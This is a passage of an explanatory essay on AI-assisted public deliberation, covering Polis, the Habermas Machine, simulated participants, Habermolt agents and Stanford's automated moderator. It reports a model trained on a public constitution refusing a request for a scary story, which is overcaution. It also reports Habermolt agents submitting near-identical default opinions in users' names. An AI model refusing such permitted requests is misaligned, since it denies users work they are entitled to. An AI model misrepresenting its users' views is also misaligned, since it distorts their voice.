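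Polis found one group that supported Uber and one that opposed it. They disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, but both wanted fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers. Opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. The designers of an ordinary survey would have had to think of the second statement themselves, and might have missed the agreement by asking only about manners.

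The participants were less than 0.01 percent of Taiwan's population and were not a random sample. Small and colleagues say the organisers stopped recruiting when they had enough people to gauge public sentiment, about as many as in an opinion poll. But if Uber drivers were more eager to join than taxi drivers, having more participants would not correct the imbalance.

The meetings supplied some of the discussion that Polis lacked, though for fewer people. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a more recent vTaiwan consultation in which 104 people voted on Polis in December 2024 and 44 attended a workshop in Taipei. The workshop participants voted before and after their discussions, so the organisers could see whether opinions had changed. But the participants were self-selected, and they did not need to have voted online.

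### Newer consultations on AI

Since 2023, AI organisations have kept the brief format but moved away from the original Polis design. The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations on AI. It developed the sixth round, on AI agents, alongside Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum, according to the project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

More than 1,000 people took part in that round. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if this makes them slower. Most also held the companies that build AI primarily responsible for it, ahead of users and regulators.

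Earlier Global Dialogues used Remesh, a platform where participants write answers and vote on one another's, much as they do on Polis. But the published results on agents are mainly answers to questions the organisers wrote, so they resemble an international opinion survey more than a Polis consultation. The organisers do not explain in the announcement how they selected participants, so it is hard to say whether the percentages apply to anyone else.

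Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum also wanted the user to give final approval before an agent did something risky. If people give the same answer after a few minutes as after a weekend of discussion, a company may not need the weekend for that question. But this comparison covers only one question and groups from different populations. Companies cannot know in advance which opinions will change with discussion. In the Indian part of Meta's forum on wearables, a majority supported always-on glasses before discussion but not after.

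In 2025, OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment*, published that August, the company described asking more than 1,000 people around the world to rank several answers to the same prompt and explain their choices. It then had an AI model rank the answers according to the Model Spec and compared the two sets of rankings. People mostly agreed with the document, and where they did not, OpenAI changed parts of it, but its staff decided which changes to accept.

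This consultation was about as small as Anthropic's, and participants also worked alone. But they judged the company's examples instead of voting on each other's statements. This gave them less control over the agenda than Polis users have, but let them see what a principle would mean in practice. Huang and colleagues had recommended showing people examples of a model's behaviour for this reason.

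One principle from Anthropic's consultation shows why examples help. The public's constitution included a principle to choose the response that is "least scary". When researchers asked the model trained on this constitution for a very scary story about death, it refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles wrote one. Many people who agree that a chatbot shouldn't be scary would probably make an exception for a user who asks for a horror story. An example or another participant might have brought this exception to their attention.

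### Does voting on statements count as deliberation?

Small and colleagues defend Polis as more than a survey, describing it as a way to extend deliberation beyond small groups. People encounter ideas from those who disagree with them, add their own and can see where opinion groups agree. Its designers deliberately left out replies to keep people from dragging a conversation off topic and to give trolls less to gain.

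*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) argues that the core task in governing deliberation is deciding "who says what when". Parliaments do this with rules of order, while platforms such as Polis can do it with algorithms that collect ideas and people's responses to them. With 10,000 participants, some system has to choose what each person sees, and an algorithm can at least apply the same rule to everyone.

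But rules of order also allow members to answer each other. On Polis, someone who disagrees with a statement can vote against it or write another one, which the original author may never see. Even when a statement includes a reason, the votes don't show what people thought of that reason. A person who disagrees with "AI should refuse medical questions because it makes mistakes" might think that AI rarely makes mistakes, or that people without a doctor need its help anyway.

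Participants also spend very little time on Polis. Gelauff, who is affiliated with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab but did his study independently, found that the typical first visit lasted about four minutes and included 28 votes, or less than nine seconds per statement. Only 16 percent of participants wrote a statement, and 8.5 percent came back for another session. Some returning visitors may have been counted as new, but most people probably left before they could read a response to anything they had written.

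A small sign of thought is that people took about 10 percent longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority than when they agreed. They may have been considering the other side, or may have found the statement confusing or annoying. Gelauff found that the difference came from brief hesitations and disappeared among votes that took longer than a minute.

Voting on statements can meet the looser definition of deliberation but not Fishkin's, because participants do not exchange reasons. Huang and colleagues, like Anthropic, call Polis a platform for deliberation, but they seem to accept that their own experiment had this limit. They suggest that letting participants deliberate with each other, "rather than just contributing individual statements and voting", could produce a more reflective result.

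Polis gives participants more equal influence over the agenda, even if they never discuss the items on it. Participants in Meta's forum on wearables could not vote on whether stores should sell AI glasses. On Polis, any of them could have added that proposal, and if the moderators accepted it, others could have voted on it within minutes.

In 2022, Austria ran five Polis conversations alongside its national climate assembly. More than 5,000 people contributed through Polis and could raise issues for the assembly to consider, but only the assembly's members met over six weekends to discuss them.

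## Can AI mediators combine the reasoning of thousands of people?

A vote on Polis shows whether someone agrees with a statement but not why. Language models can process thousands of written reasons far faster than a human moderator, so they might ease the limit on how many people can be heard.

The best-tested AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which collects written opinions from a group and drafts a statement that all the members might accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They were split into groups of about five, so the claim that the method would work for thousands in a single group is an extrapolation.

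### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Participants do not talk to each other. Each round covers one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each participant spends five minutes writing a private opinion. The average length was 65 words, and most people gave reasons.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements, perhaps 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
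3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the statements that participants will see.
5. Participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements in response, and participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

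The third and fourth steps form a simulated election. Suppose five people discuss how a chatbot should respond to requests for medical advice, and the first model drafts three statements: the chatbot should answer freely, it should answer but refer serious cases to a doctor, and it should refuse.

| Number of people | Predicted first choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Answer freely | Answer and refer | Refuse |
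| 1 | Answer and refer | Answer freely | Refuse |
| 2 | Refuse | Answer and refer | Answer freely |

If only first choices counted, "answer and refer" would come last. But the Habermas Machine can use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Three of the five people prefer "answer and refer" to answering freely, and three prefer it to refusing, so it wins. If no statement beats all the others, the method compares chains of pairwise wins. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful because a language model can easily word the same compromise in several ways.

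The result depends on the predictions. If the model wrongly swaps the first two choices of the one person in the middle row, "answer freely" beats both alternatives by three votes to two. Participants can correct this mistake in their own vote only if "answer and refer" is still among the statements they see.

The researchers trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings. They also tested versions of the system with parts removed. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later paper by many of the same researchers, the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement.

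### What the 2024 experiments found

| Experiment | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with human mediators | 439 | Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time |
| Three main experiments | 1,692 | Participants preferred the revised statement 64–68% of the time, and agreement within groups rose |
| Revision with and without critiques | 245 | Statements that used the critiques ranked higher |
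| Reading opinions without a mediator | 372 | Agreement within groups did not change |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Agreement within groups rose |

The human mediators were participants, not professionals. The researchers trained them and offered a bonus for winning statements, but gave them no chance to revise their statements after critiques. The AI's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

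A 56 percent preference is modest. The AI's speed matters more for large consultations, because it wrote each statement in seconds while people needed several minutes.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. In the three main experiments, the average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one group out of five. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 percent of rounds and had not changed in 60 percent.

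The researchers also tested whether reading other people's opinions would cause this shift without a mediator. Participants read and rated each other's opinions, and their groups stayed as divided as before. But opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having any mediator propose common ground. The experiment without a mediator did not compare mediation with conversation, since participants could not reply to each other.

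The virtual citizens' assembly was the only experiment with a representative sample. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

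The assembly had no briefing materials or expert testimony, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts, so its statement may repeat participants' factual errors. Most participants in Meta's wearables forum did not know what kind of data language models use, and a mediator that only combines their opinions would not have given them that information. An organiser could add experts and briefing materials, but then each person would need far more than 15 minutes.

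### Majorities and minorities in a group of five

An AI mediator could win wide endorsement by stating the majority's view and ignoring everyone else's. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They drew a line from the texts that agreed with a proposal to those that disagreed, then located each opinion and group statement on it to estimate how much weight a statement gave to each side.

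On average, the minority made up 29 percent of its group. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, in proportion to the minority's size. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The critiques therefore seem to have given the minority a second chance to influence the wording.

With these averages, each member of the minority had about 1.4 times as much influence on the revised text as each member of the majority. Group-aware consensus on Polis also favours smaller groups, but its designers chose the formula for that purpose, whereas here the extra weight emerged from the critiques. Whether this weight violates political equality depends on what the statement is for. It would distort a count of opinions, but it may be reasonable in a text that both sides have to accept.

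The measurement is rough, since an opinion's position on the line explained only about 41 percent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed with the proposal. Although the text gave the minority extra weight, people's opinions overall moved toward the majority, which grew in about 30 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) replaced one participant's critique with an AI-written one in the same system and found that the revised statement changed little. They also observed that the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ greatly from the rest. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since two people out of five who make the same complaint may get extra weight, while one person with an unusual complaint may get none.

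### From five people to a thousand

Tessler and colleagues suggested that the method could work for hundreds of people, because newer language models can take in a thousand opinions at once. At 65 words each, that is 65,000 words, the length of a short novel. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* accepts that a model that can take in this much text might still not produce a good result. A statement written to please a large and varied group might be bland, and it would be hard to tell whether the model had invented some of the opinions.

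The paper therefore proposes merging opinions level by level. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the mediator would write a statement of common ground for each table. It would then combine the 100 statements in ten clusters of ten, and the ten resulting statements into one. The mediator would write 111 statements in all, each based on at most ten texts. Each extra level multiplies the number of people by ten, so a million people would need six levels and a billion would need nine.

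The researchers present this as an idea to test and report no trial of it. Even the first level would use groups twice as large as those in the 2024 experiments. A harder problem is that the proposal does not specify who would critique the statements at the higher levels. In the experiments, everyone whose opinion went into a statement could criticise it. At the top level, the mediator would then again have to combine 1,000 contributions at once, all of them critiques of one text. Each table could send a delegate instead, but then most participants would have no say in the final wording.

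#### Errors could grow from one level to the next

Suppose 40 percent of the 1,000 people oppose a proposal and organisers assign everyone to tables at random. Opponents would be the majority at about 17 of the 100 tables and supporters at about 63, with about 20 evenly split. If each table reported only its majority's view, the opponents' share would fall from 40 percent of the people to about 17 percent of the tables, and it would fall further at the next level.

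The Habermas Machine blends opinions, so it would probably lose less than this. But its revised statements gave minorities extra weight, and doing this three times could exaggerate their support. We cannot tell from experiments with one level which effect would be stronger.

A specific objection could also disappear. If it had an 80 percent chance of surviving each merger, it would have a 51 percent chance of reaching the final statement after three levels and 13 percent after nine. These figures assume that the chances are independent. An objection would be more likely to survive if many tables raised it, and probably less likely if only one did.

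#### Who could check the result?

At 240 words a minute, someone would need about four and a half hours to read 1,000 opinions and compare them with the final statement. The tables make this much easier, because ten opinions take less than three minutes to read. But participants would have to see their neighbours' opinions, which the 2024 procedure kept private.

Checking each step separately would not catch every problem, because an objection could gradually disappear over several levels even if all 111 statements were reasonable summaries of the texts directly below them. Someone would have to trace the objection through every level to find the loss. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests using AI critics to help, and cites an experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. Organisers would then need evidence that the critics notice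 missing minority views as well as factual mistakes.

#### Would the final statement mean anything?

Some evidence on bland statements comes from Habermolt, a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of turning the agents' opinions into a shared statement, using ten deliberations. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how easily a policymaker could act on it.

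The platform's usual method, in which agents write statements and rank them with the Schulze method, was the most representative. But the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 for being actionable, where 2 means a statement gives a direction without specifics. When the researchers told a single model to be specific, its statements scored 3.9 and 2.9.

Low and colleagues conclude that statements have to trade specificity against representativeness. This makes sense, since naming a deadline or a responsible agency gives people something to reject. But their two judges disagreed about how much representativeness the specific statements lost. One judge preferred the specific statement to a basic summary for 26 percent of the agents, and the other preferred it for 87 percent. No person rated any of the statements, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

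A vague statement would be of little use to an AI developer. The public's constitution in Anthropic's Polis consultation already included an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities". An AI mediator that merges opinions several times could produce more vague principles like this one.

### What AI summaries leave out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides evidence on larger groups. Researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated an AI summary on measures including how well it represented their view. The researchers used these ratings to train a model that scores summaries, then applied it to summaries by 18 language models.

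To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on US tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. All 18 models' summaries represented people who answered yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. When the researchers divided participants at random as a check, the gap was 0.002 or less.

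For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only about 0.07. Whether a person holds a minority view may therefore matter at least as much as the choice of model.

People may misjudge how unusual their opinions are, so the researchers also used software to find opinions with rare content or reasoning. For most models, these opinions also scored lower, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The groups of people identified by the two methods overlapped by less than 10 percent.

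The average score does not show which omissions matter. One participant used AI to help ferment kombucha, which a policy summary could reasonably leave out. Another valued being able to talk to AI about post-traumatic stress without being judged. Few people may share that experience, but it would matter a great deal to a company deciding how its chatbot should respond to distress.

The scoring model also limits how much the results can show. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgments, where 1 would be perfect agreement. None of the general-purpose language models that the researchers tried as judges exceeded 0.4. But if the scoring model is worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary than common ones, some of the gap could come from the scoring.

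Scores improved as the number of opinions grew from ten to about 100, then levelled off up to 300, the largest number in that test. The researchers see the plateau as a failure to use the extra opinions. It can also be read more favourably, because the summaries did not get worse. The low scores for small sets are more worrying for the plan to merge 1,000 people's views, since each step would combine only ten texts. The tasks are not identical, though, and participants in the Habermas Machine can correct a statement, unlike the people in this study.

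### Equal votes with unequal predictions

Each participant has one vote in the simulated election, but that vote gives them little influence if the model predicts it wrongly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* compares this to a confusing ballot that some voters struggle to fill in. Language models may be less accurate for people who write in languages other than English or in non-standard English. People over 65 were under-represented in the Habermas Machine's training data. The system performed about as well with the representative assembly as with the other participants, but average performance can be good even when predictions for one group are poor.

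Suppose the model predicts 90 percent of one group's pairwise preferences correctly and 70 percent of another's. If each error reverses a preference, the wrong predictions cancel out an equal number of correct ones. The first group then keeps 80 percent of its influence on average (90 minus 10), and the second keeps 40 percent (70 minus 30). Members of the first group therefore have twice as much influence as members of the second, even though everyone has one vote.

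Organisers could show participants their predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes. They could also send participants a follow-up question when a prediction is uncertain. These measures would help people who notice a mistake and have time to fix it, but with thousands of participants, most of the election would still depend on predictions nobody had checked.

People could also try to manipulate the system. An earlier version added up how strongly people were predicted to like each statement, so people could gain influence by exaggerating. Using rankings instead reduces this problem, but participants can still misstate their opinions, and an organised group could learn by trial and error what works.

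The operator has a different kind of influence because it chooses the voting rule. Changing the rule could strengthen the majority or protect the most dissatisfied person. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the scholar Palomo Hernández's argument that the training data, the goal and the method of combining opinions all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. If an AI company runs the mediator, participants have no vote on those assumptions unless the company offers them one, even if they are equal to one another.

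### Is it deliberation if nobody talks?

The Habermas Machine works like a mediator who meets each side privately and carries proposals between them. Participants give reasons, read a statement that draws on other people's reasons, and object to it. This involves more deliberation than voting on Polis or reflecting alone.

AI mediation still lacks what Friess, Weinmann and Warné (2025), in *AI and Deliberation*, call reciprocity, meaning that participants refer and reply to each other's statements. They reviewed 171 works on AI in online discussions and found that 115 dealt with rationality, for example by mapping arguments, while few dealt with reciprocity.

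People may be more honest in private mediation, when nobody is watching, and a confident speaker cannot dominate. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants often said they had learned about other views and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one.

When an AI mediator rewrites an argument, nobody has to defend it. Someone who opposes medical advice from chatbots might read that "some members worry about mistakes", but she cannot ask the others why they accept the risk. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that private mediation may not build the trust and empathy that can come from meeting opponents, and that people may need this trust to carry out an agreement.

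The philosophical objection is to the Habermas Machine's goal of selecting statements that people are likely to endorse. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, the critic Volpe argues that this goal may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised around reaching consensus. Fishkin's worry about pressure to agree is more practical. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it.

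That reply works if the statement makes the disagreement clear. It is weaker if the system learns that vague wording wins more support, because the statement would then hide the conflict that participants should be discussing.

Under Fishkin's definition, the Habermas Machine supplies only part of deliberation. Participants exchange reasons indirectly, and they get good information only if organisers add it. To test how much is lost in the indirect exchange, researchers could give everyone the same briefing materials, randomly assign them to the mediator or a live discussion, and compare what they learn, whether they can explain their opponents' reasons and how their opinions change.

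### More capacity does not bring more people

An AI mediator greatly reduces the cost of each extra participant. The developer with 10,000 hours of people's time available could put 40,000 people through one 15-minute round, or 500 through a twenty-hour weekend. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, make a similar argument for AI-assisted deliberation in general, because computing replaces most of the staff time. But they warn that people need time to understand others and reconsider their own views, and that AI should not try to speed this up.

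People also need a reason to take part. Someone in a group of five may recognise her own critique in the revised statement, but in a group of a million she probably won't, so she again has little reason to inform herself, a problem known as rational ignorance. Tessler and colleagues paid most of their participants through a research platform, and nothing depended on the outcome. It is still unclear whether people would take part in good faith if a real policy were at stake.

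*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. The participants were reacting to the idea and had not tried a real system. If the finding holds in practice, it would especially harm consultations about AI, because the people most worried about the subject would be the least likely to take part.

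### When a model takes part in a person's place

Since people's time is the remaining limit, some researchers have tried replacing people with simulated participants, which are models that predict what a person would say or choose. The Habermas Machine does this for one step, when it predicts how people would rank the candidate statements. Jarrett and colleagues, who also worked at Google DeepMind, extended the idea to the critiques.

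Researchers trained models on opinions and critiques from 1,828 participants and tested them on 462 others. For each person, the model received the question, the person's real opinion and the draft statement, and wrote the critique the person might have written. The mediator then revised the statement, and another model estimated how much each participant would agree with the result. When critiques from trained models replaced one or all of the participants' critiques, estimated agreement fell slightly or not at all. With untrained models, it fell significantly.

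A simulated participant can omit the objection of the person it represents. In one example, a person in the study accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model generated a response with the same objection. The smaller one generated a response that left it out, agreeing with the draft and saying that it captured the nuances well.

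The test was also weak because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques, so replacing one critique with a poor imitation often makes little difference. Jarrett and colleagues define a good representative as one that leads to the same outcome as the real person would, even if it uses different words. By this definition, if a mediator ignores someone completely, any simulated participant represents her perfectly, even one that says the opposite of what she thinks. Meeting the definition can show that replacing her does no further harm, but not that the mediator considered her views fairly.

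No participant judged the simulated critiques or the resulting statements. The researchers accept that only people can ultimately confirm whether a model represents them, and say they built the models for simulations, not to replace human accountability in decisions.

Habermolt goes further, because its agents also write the opinions. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the answers and joins deliberations at set intervals without asking the user again. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks other agents' statements and can propose its own. Users can edit everything. By May 2026, the platform's 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

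Opinions that agents wrote without a user interview on the topic resembled each other more than those written after one, with average similarities of 0.75 and 0.65, where 1 means identical. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about the user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues think the opinions may reflect the language model's usual view of a topic instead of the users' views. The evidence is limited, since only 33 opinions followed a topic interview and the users interviewed may have been unusual.

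If the explanation is right, AI agents could seriously undermine political equality even if each user has only one. A hundred agents with the same default opinion would give the company that trained the model something like a hundred votes, and the result could look like a broad public consensus.

Users were supposed to prevent this by correcting their agents. Only 8 of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one, even though the platform emails users weekly about an action they may want to check. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, but rational ignorance also gives people little reason to check an agent's opinion. A user's correction could apply to future deliberations, but similar mistakes in past ones remained until the user found and fixed each of them.

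### Predicting consent and obtaining it

A defender of simulated participants could point out that a deliberative poll is also a prediction of what other people would think. If a model could make the same prediction for less money, it might seem just as good a guide.

A deliberative poll records what a random sample of real people think after hearing the arguments, so its results have a known margin of error. A model's predictions of considered opinion have no such margin, so to check them on a new question, researchers would have to convene people to deliberate on that question and compare the results.

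Even an accurate prediction would not answer Lafont's objection, because predicting that people would agree does not mean they have agreed. The objection concerns the people outside the sample in a deliberative poll, but it applies to everyone in a simulation. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) objects on similar grounds to simulating populations without their participation. It also calls for accountability and warns against treating simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results.

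Habermolt's users chose to have an agent, which gives them a better claim to have consented, but this doesn't mean they agree with each opinion it submits. A user who has discussed a topic with her agent and read its opinion may have good reason to expect it to reflect her values, so her deference would not be blind in Lafont's sense. Someone whose agent joins deliberations she has never heard of has much less reason to trust it, particularly if its opinions closely resemble those of other people's agents.

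A safer use of simulations is to test a consultation before it begins. An organiser could run simulated participants through a draft procedure to find confusing questions or see how the mediator handles an unusual objection, and then invite real people to take part. *Agora* uses AI personas for teaching instead. The personas draw on real people's voices and let users practise finding consensus, so nobody has to treat their agreement as the public's decision.

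## Can many small groups run by AI add up to mass deliberation?

AI mediators and simulated participants both reduce the time people have to spend with each other. Fishkin and Ackerman's proposal for Deliberation Day instead keeps live discussion and has a whole country deliberate in small groups at once. The plan would need a huge number of moderators, but software can now do much of their work.

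### The cost of Deliberation Day

Ackerman and Fishkin wanted to hold the event shortly before a national election, so that citizens could question politicians from competing parties as well as experts. Each participant would receive $150.

If half of the 250 million American adults took part, paying them would cost $18.75 billion. The country would need 250,000 gatherings of 500 people and more than ten million groups of a dozen. Paying a moderator for each group $300 for the day would add about $3.1 billion. Finding ten million people who could keep their own opinions out of the discussion might be harder than finding the money.

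Fishkin now wants to reduce the cost by holding the discussions online. But he accepts that participants in Deliberation Day, unlike those in a deliberative poll, would select themselves, because everyone could come. Unless nearly everyone took part, their conclusions would not show what the whole public would think. In return, many more people would experience deliberation, and those who stayed away would have chosen to.

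### What the automated moderator does

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the video platform that Stanford researchers have been developing since 2018. The platform works best with groups of 8 to 15 people. Anyone who wants to speak clicks a button and joins a queue that the whole group can see. A turn normally lasts up to 45 seconds. Another participant can interrupt for 15 seconds, perhaps to report a sound problem, which pauses the speaker's timer.

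If someone says nothing for about three minutes, the software usually sends them a private invitation to speak. Some invitations include an argument the group has hardly discussed, taken from a list the organisers checked beforehand.

The group largely controls its own pace. Any participant can call a private vote on moving to the next topic, and the group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree. If a group overruns its time on a topic by 20 percent, the software moves it on anyway. At the end, participants each write a question for the experts, improve the questions together and rank them to choose two. An algorithm can then, within minutes, combine similar questions from all the groups.

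AI plays a limited part in running these groups. It transcribes speech, flags abusive language to human supervisors and tracks which arguments have come up, but it does not summarise the discussion, correct false statements or look for consensus. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, Landemore, a Yale political theorist who wants ordinary citizens to have a much larger role in government, compares the moderator to "a smart clock".

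Early tests compared the visible queue with a weighted one that was slightly more equitable but harder to understand. The designers chose the visible queue, giving up a little political equality so that participants could see that the rules were fair.

The platform still needs administrators, observers and a help desk to oversee each event, so staff numbers would probably grow with attendance, though far more slowly than if every group needed its own moderator.

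### Comparisons with human moderators

The best test took place in Finland in 2023. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned 671 people, recruited from a random sample of 30,000, to discuss drug policy and fuel taxes in person with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on the Stanford platform without human moderators. All participants received briefing materials and could question experts.

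Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament* that opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings. For example, support for legalising cannabis rose and support for scrapping the excise duty on diesel fell. Kaisa Herne, one of the researchers, said the automated discussions were considerably cheaper to organise.

This is good evidence that automation does not change the results much. But with about 220 people in each setting, a simple comparison of final support between two settings has a margin of error of about nine points, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect. Similar changes of opinion also do not prove that the discussions were equally good, because much of the change may have come from the briefing materials and experts, which were the same in every setting.

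Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held in a randomised comparison in Nepal, which used an audio-only version of the platform. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found no evidence that its online workshops performed worse than in-person ones on key measures, though people enjoyed meeting in person slightly more. Nesta's workshops had human facilitators, so they tested the effect of meeting online but not the effect of automation.

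*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* (Fishkin et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment on climate and energy policy. A representative sample of 962 Americans deliberated on the platform in 104 groups, while a control group of 661 only answered the surveys. Opinions changed significantly compared with the control group on 22 of the 27 questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more.

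Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people at other events had rated human moderators. That comparison is weaker than the Finnish one, because the events differed in other ways too. Comparison with the control group shows that the whole process changed opinions, but not whether human moderators would have changed them more.

### How long do people talk?

More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025. They would fill 60 of the 250,000 gatherings in the Deliberation Day example.

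Gelauff and colleagues also record the total time participants spent in their groups. The averages below are that total divided by the number of participants, and they exclude the sessions with experts.

| Event | Participants | Group time scheduled | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and energy, United States, 2021 | 1,262 | 5 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Bullying in virtual reality, 32 countries, 2022 | 7,863 | 5 hours | 2.4 hours |
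| Chatbots, four countries, 2023 | 1,602 | 3.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Drug policy and fuel taxes, Finland, 2023 | 266 | 5.8 hours | 3.5 hours |
| AI agents, India and United States, 2025 | 535 | 2.5 hours | 1.7 hours |

These counts include everyone assigned to a group, even people who left early or missed later sessions, and someone who changed devices may appear twice. People who stayed to the end therefore talked for longer than the averages suggest. Published results usually count only those who completed both the before and after surveys, which is why the climate study reports 962 participants instead of 1,262.

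The 2025 event on AI agents was the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's Industry-Wide Forum. In a group of ten, 1.7 hours gives each person about ten minutes to speak. That is far more exchange than Polis allows, but less than a reader might expect from the word "weekend".

### France's Great National Debate

France tried to involve its whole population without such software. In late 2018, a rise in fuel tax set off the Yellow Vest protests, and President Emmanuel Macron responded with a two-month Great National Debate on taxation, public services, the environment and democracy.

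About 500,000 people attended some 10,000 local meetings, and between 500,000 and 1.5 million contributed online. Landemore conservatively estimates that 1.5 percent of the population took part. That matches the meeting attendance plus the lower online figure, which total one million of France's 67 million people if nobody did both.

The participants were also unrepresentative. Retired people, men and Macron's supporters were over-represented at the local meetings. Working-class people from the edges of cities, who had started the Yellow Vest protests, mostly stayed away.

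Much of the debate involved little deliberation. The government's website let people post opinions but not reply to each other. At local meetings, the chairs had usually appointed themselves, and no facilitators shared out speaking time. Companies used automated text analysis to sort millions of online contributions. Today's language models could sort them better, but that would not make up for the lack of discussion among contributors.

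Landemore finds more promise in 21 regional assemblies of about 1,400 people in total, chosen by lot. Twelve of 18 assemblies called for a new form of democratic governance to manage the transition to a greener economy. One organiser told her that this convinced Macron to convene a citizens' convention on climate.

This kind of agreement matters if small groups are to add up to mass deliberation. The French sociologist Dominique Schnapper has argued that the same people might reach a different conclusion if someone else spoke first. If many separate assemblies reach the same conclusion, chance becomes a less likely explanation. But organisers began the French assemblies with a presentation on the debate so far, which could have pushed them all towards the same conclusion.

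### One online space or 670,000 assemblies?

Landemore considers two ways to go further. One, Cyril Velikanov's Mass Online Deliberation, puts everyone in a single online space. Participants write proposals and comments, an algorithm groups similar ones to give an overview, and randomly chosen participants moderate and rate what others have written. Landemore would let AI do the sorting, moderating and translating, so that people only had to judge the proposals.

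She doubts that this would produce much deliberation. Nobody could read more than a small part of what others wrote, and in such a large crowd most people would be tempted to leave the work to someone else. Participants would also select themselves, so greater numbers would not make them representative. A Finnish consultation on off-road traffic law has tested the rating stage, but the design as a whole is untested.

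Her alternative builds on the French regional assemblies. Organisers would randomly assign all 67 million people in France to 670,000 assemblies of 100, then shuffle them into new assemblies after each round until everyone had talked to everyone else.

If each person met 99 new people every weekend, it would take about 677,000 weekends, or 13,000 years, for everyone to meet everyone else. Random shuffling would take longer, because people would often be grouped with others they had already met. Landemore accepts that full rotation would be too slow and repetitive.

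People can hear the main arguments without meeting everyone. If one person in 100 holds a certain view, each participant has a 63 percent chance of meeting at least one of them on the first weekend and a 99 percent chance after five weekends. If only one person in 10,000 holds it, the chance after five weekends is 5 percent. So a few weekends would introduce people to most common views and many minority ones, if the people who held them spoke up.

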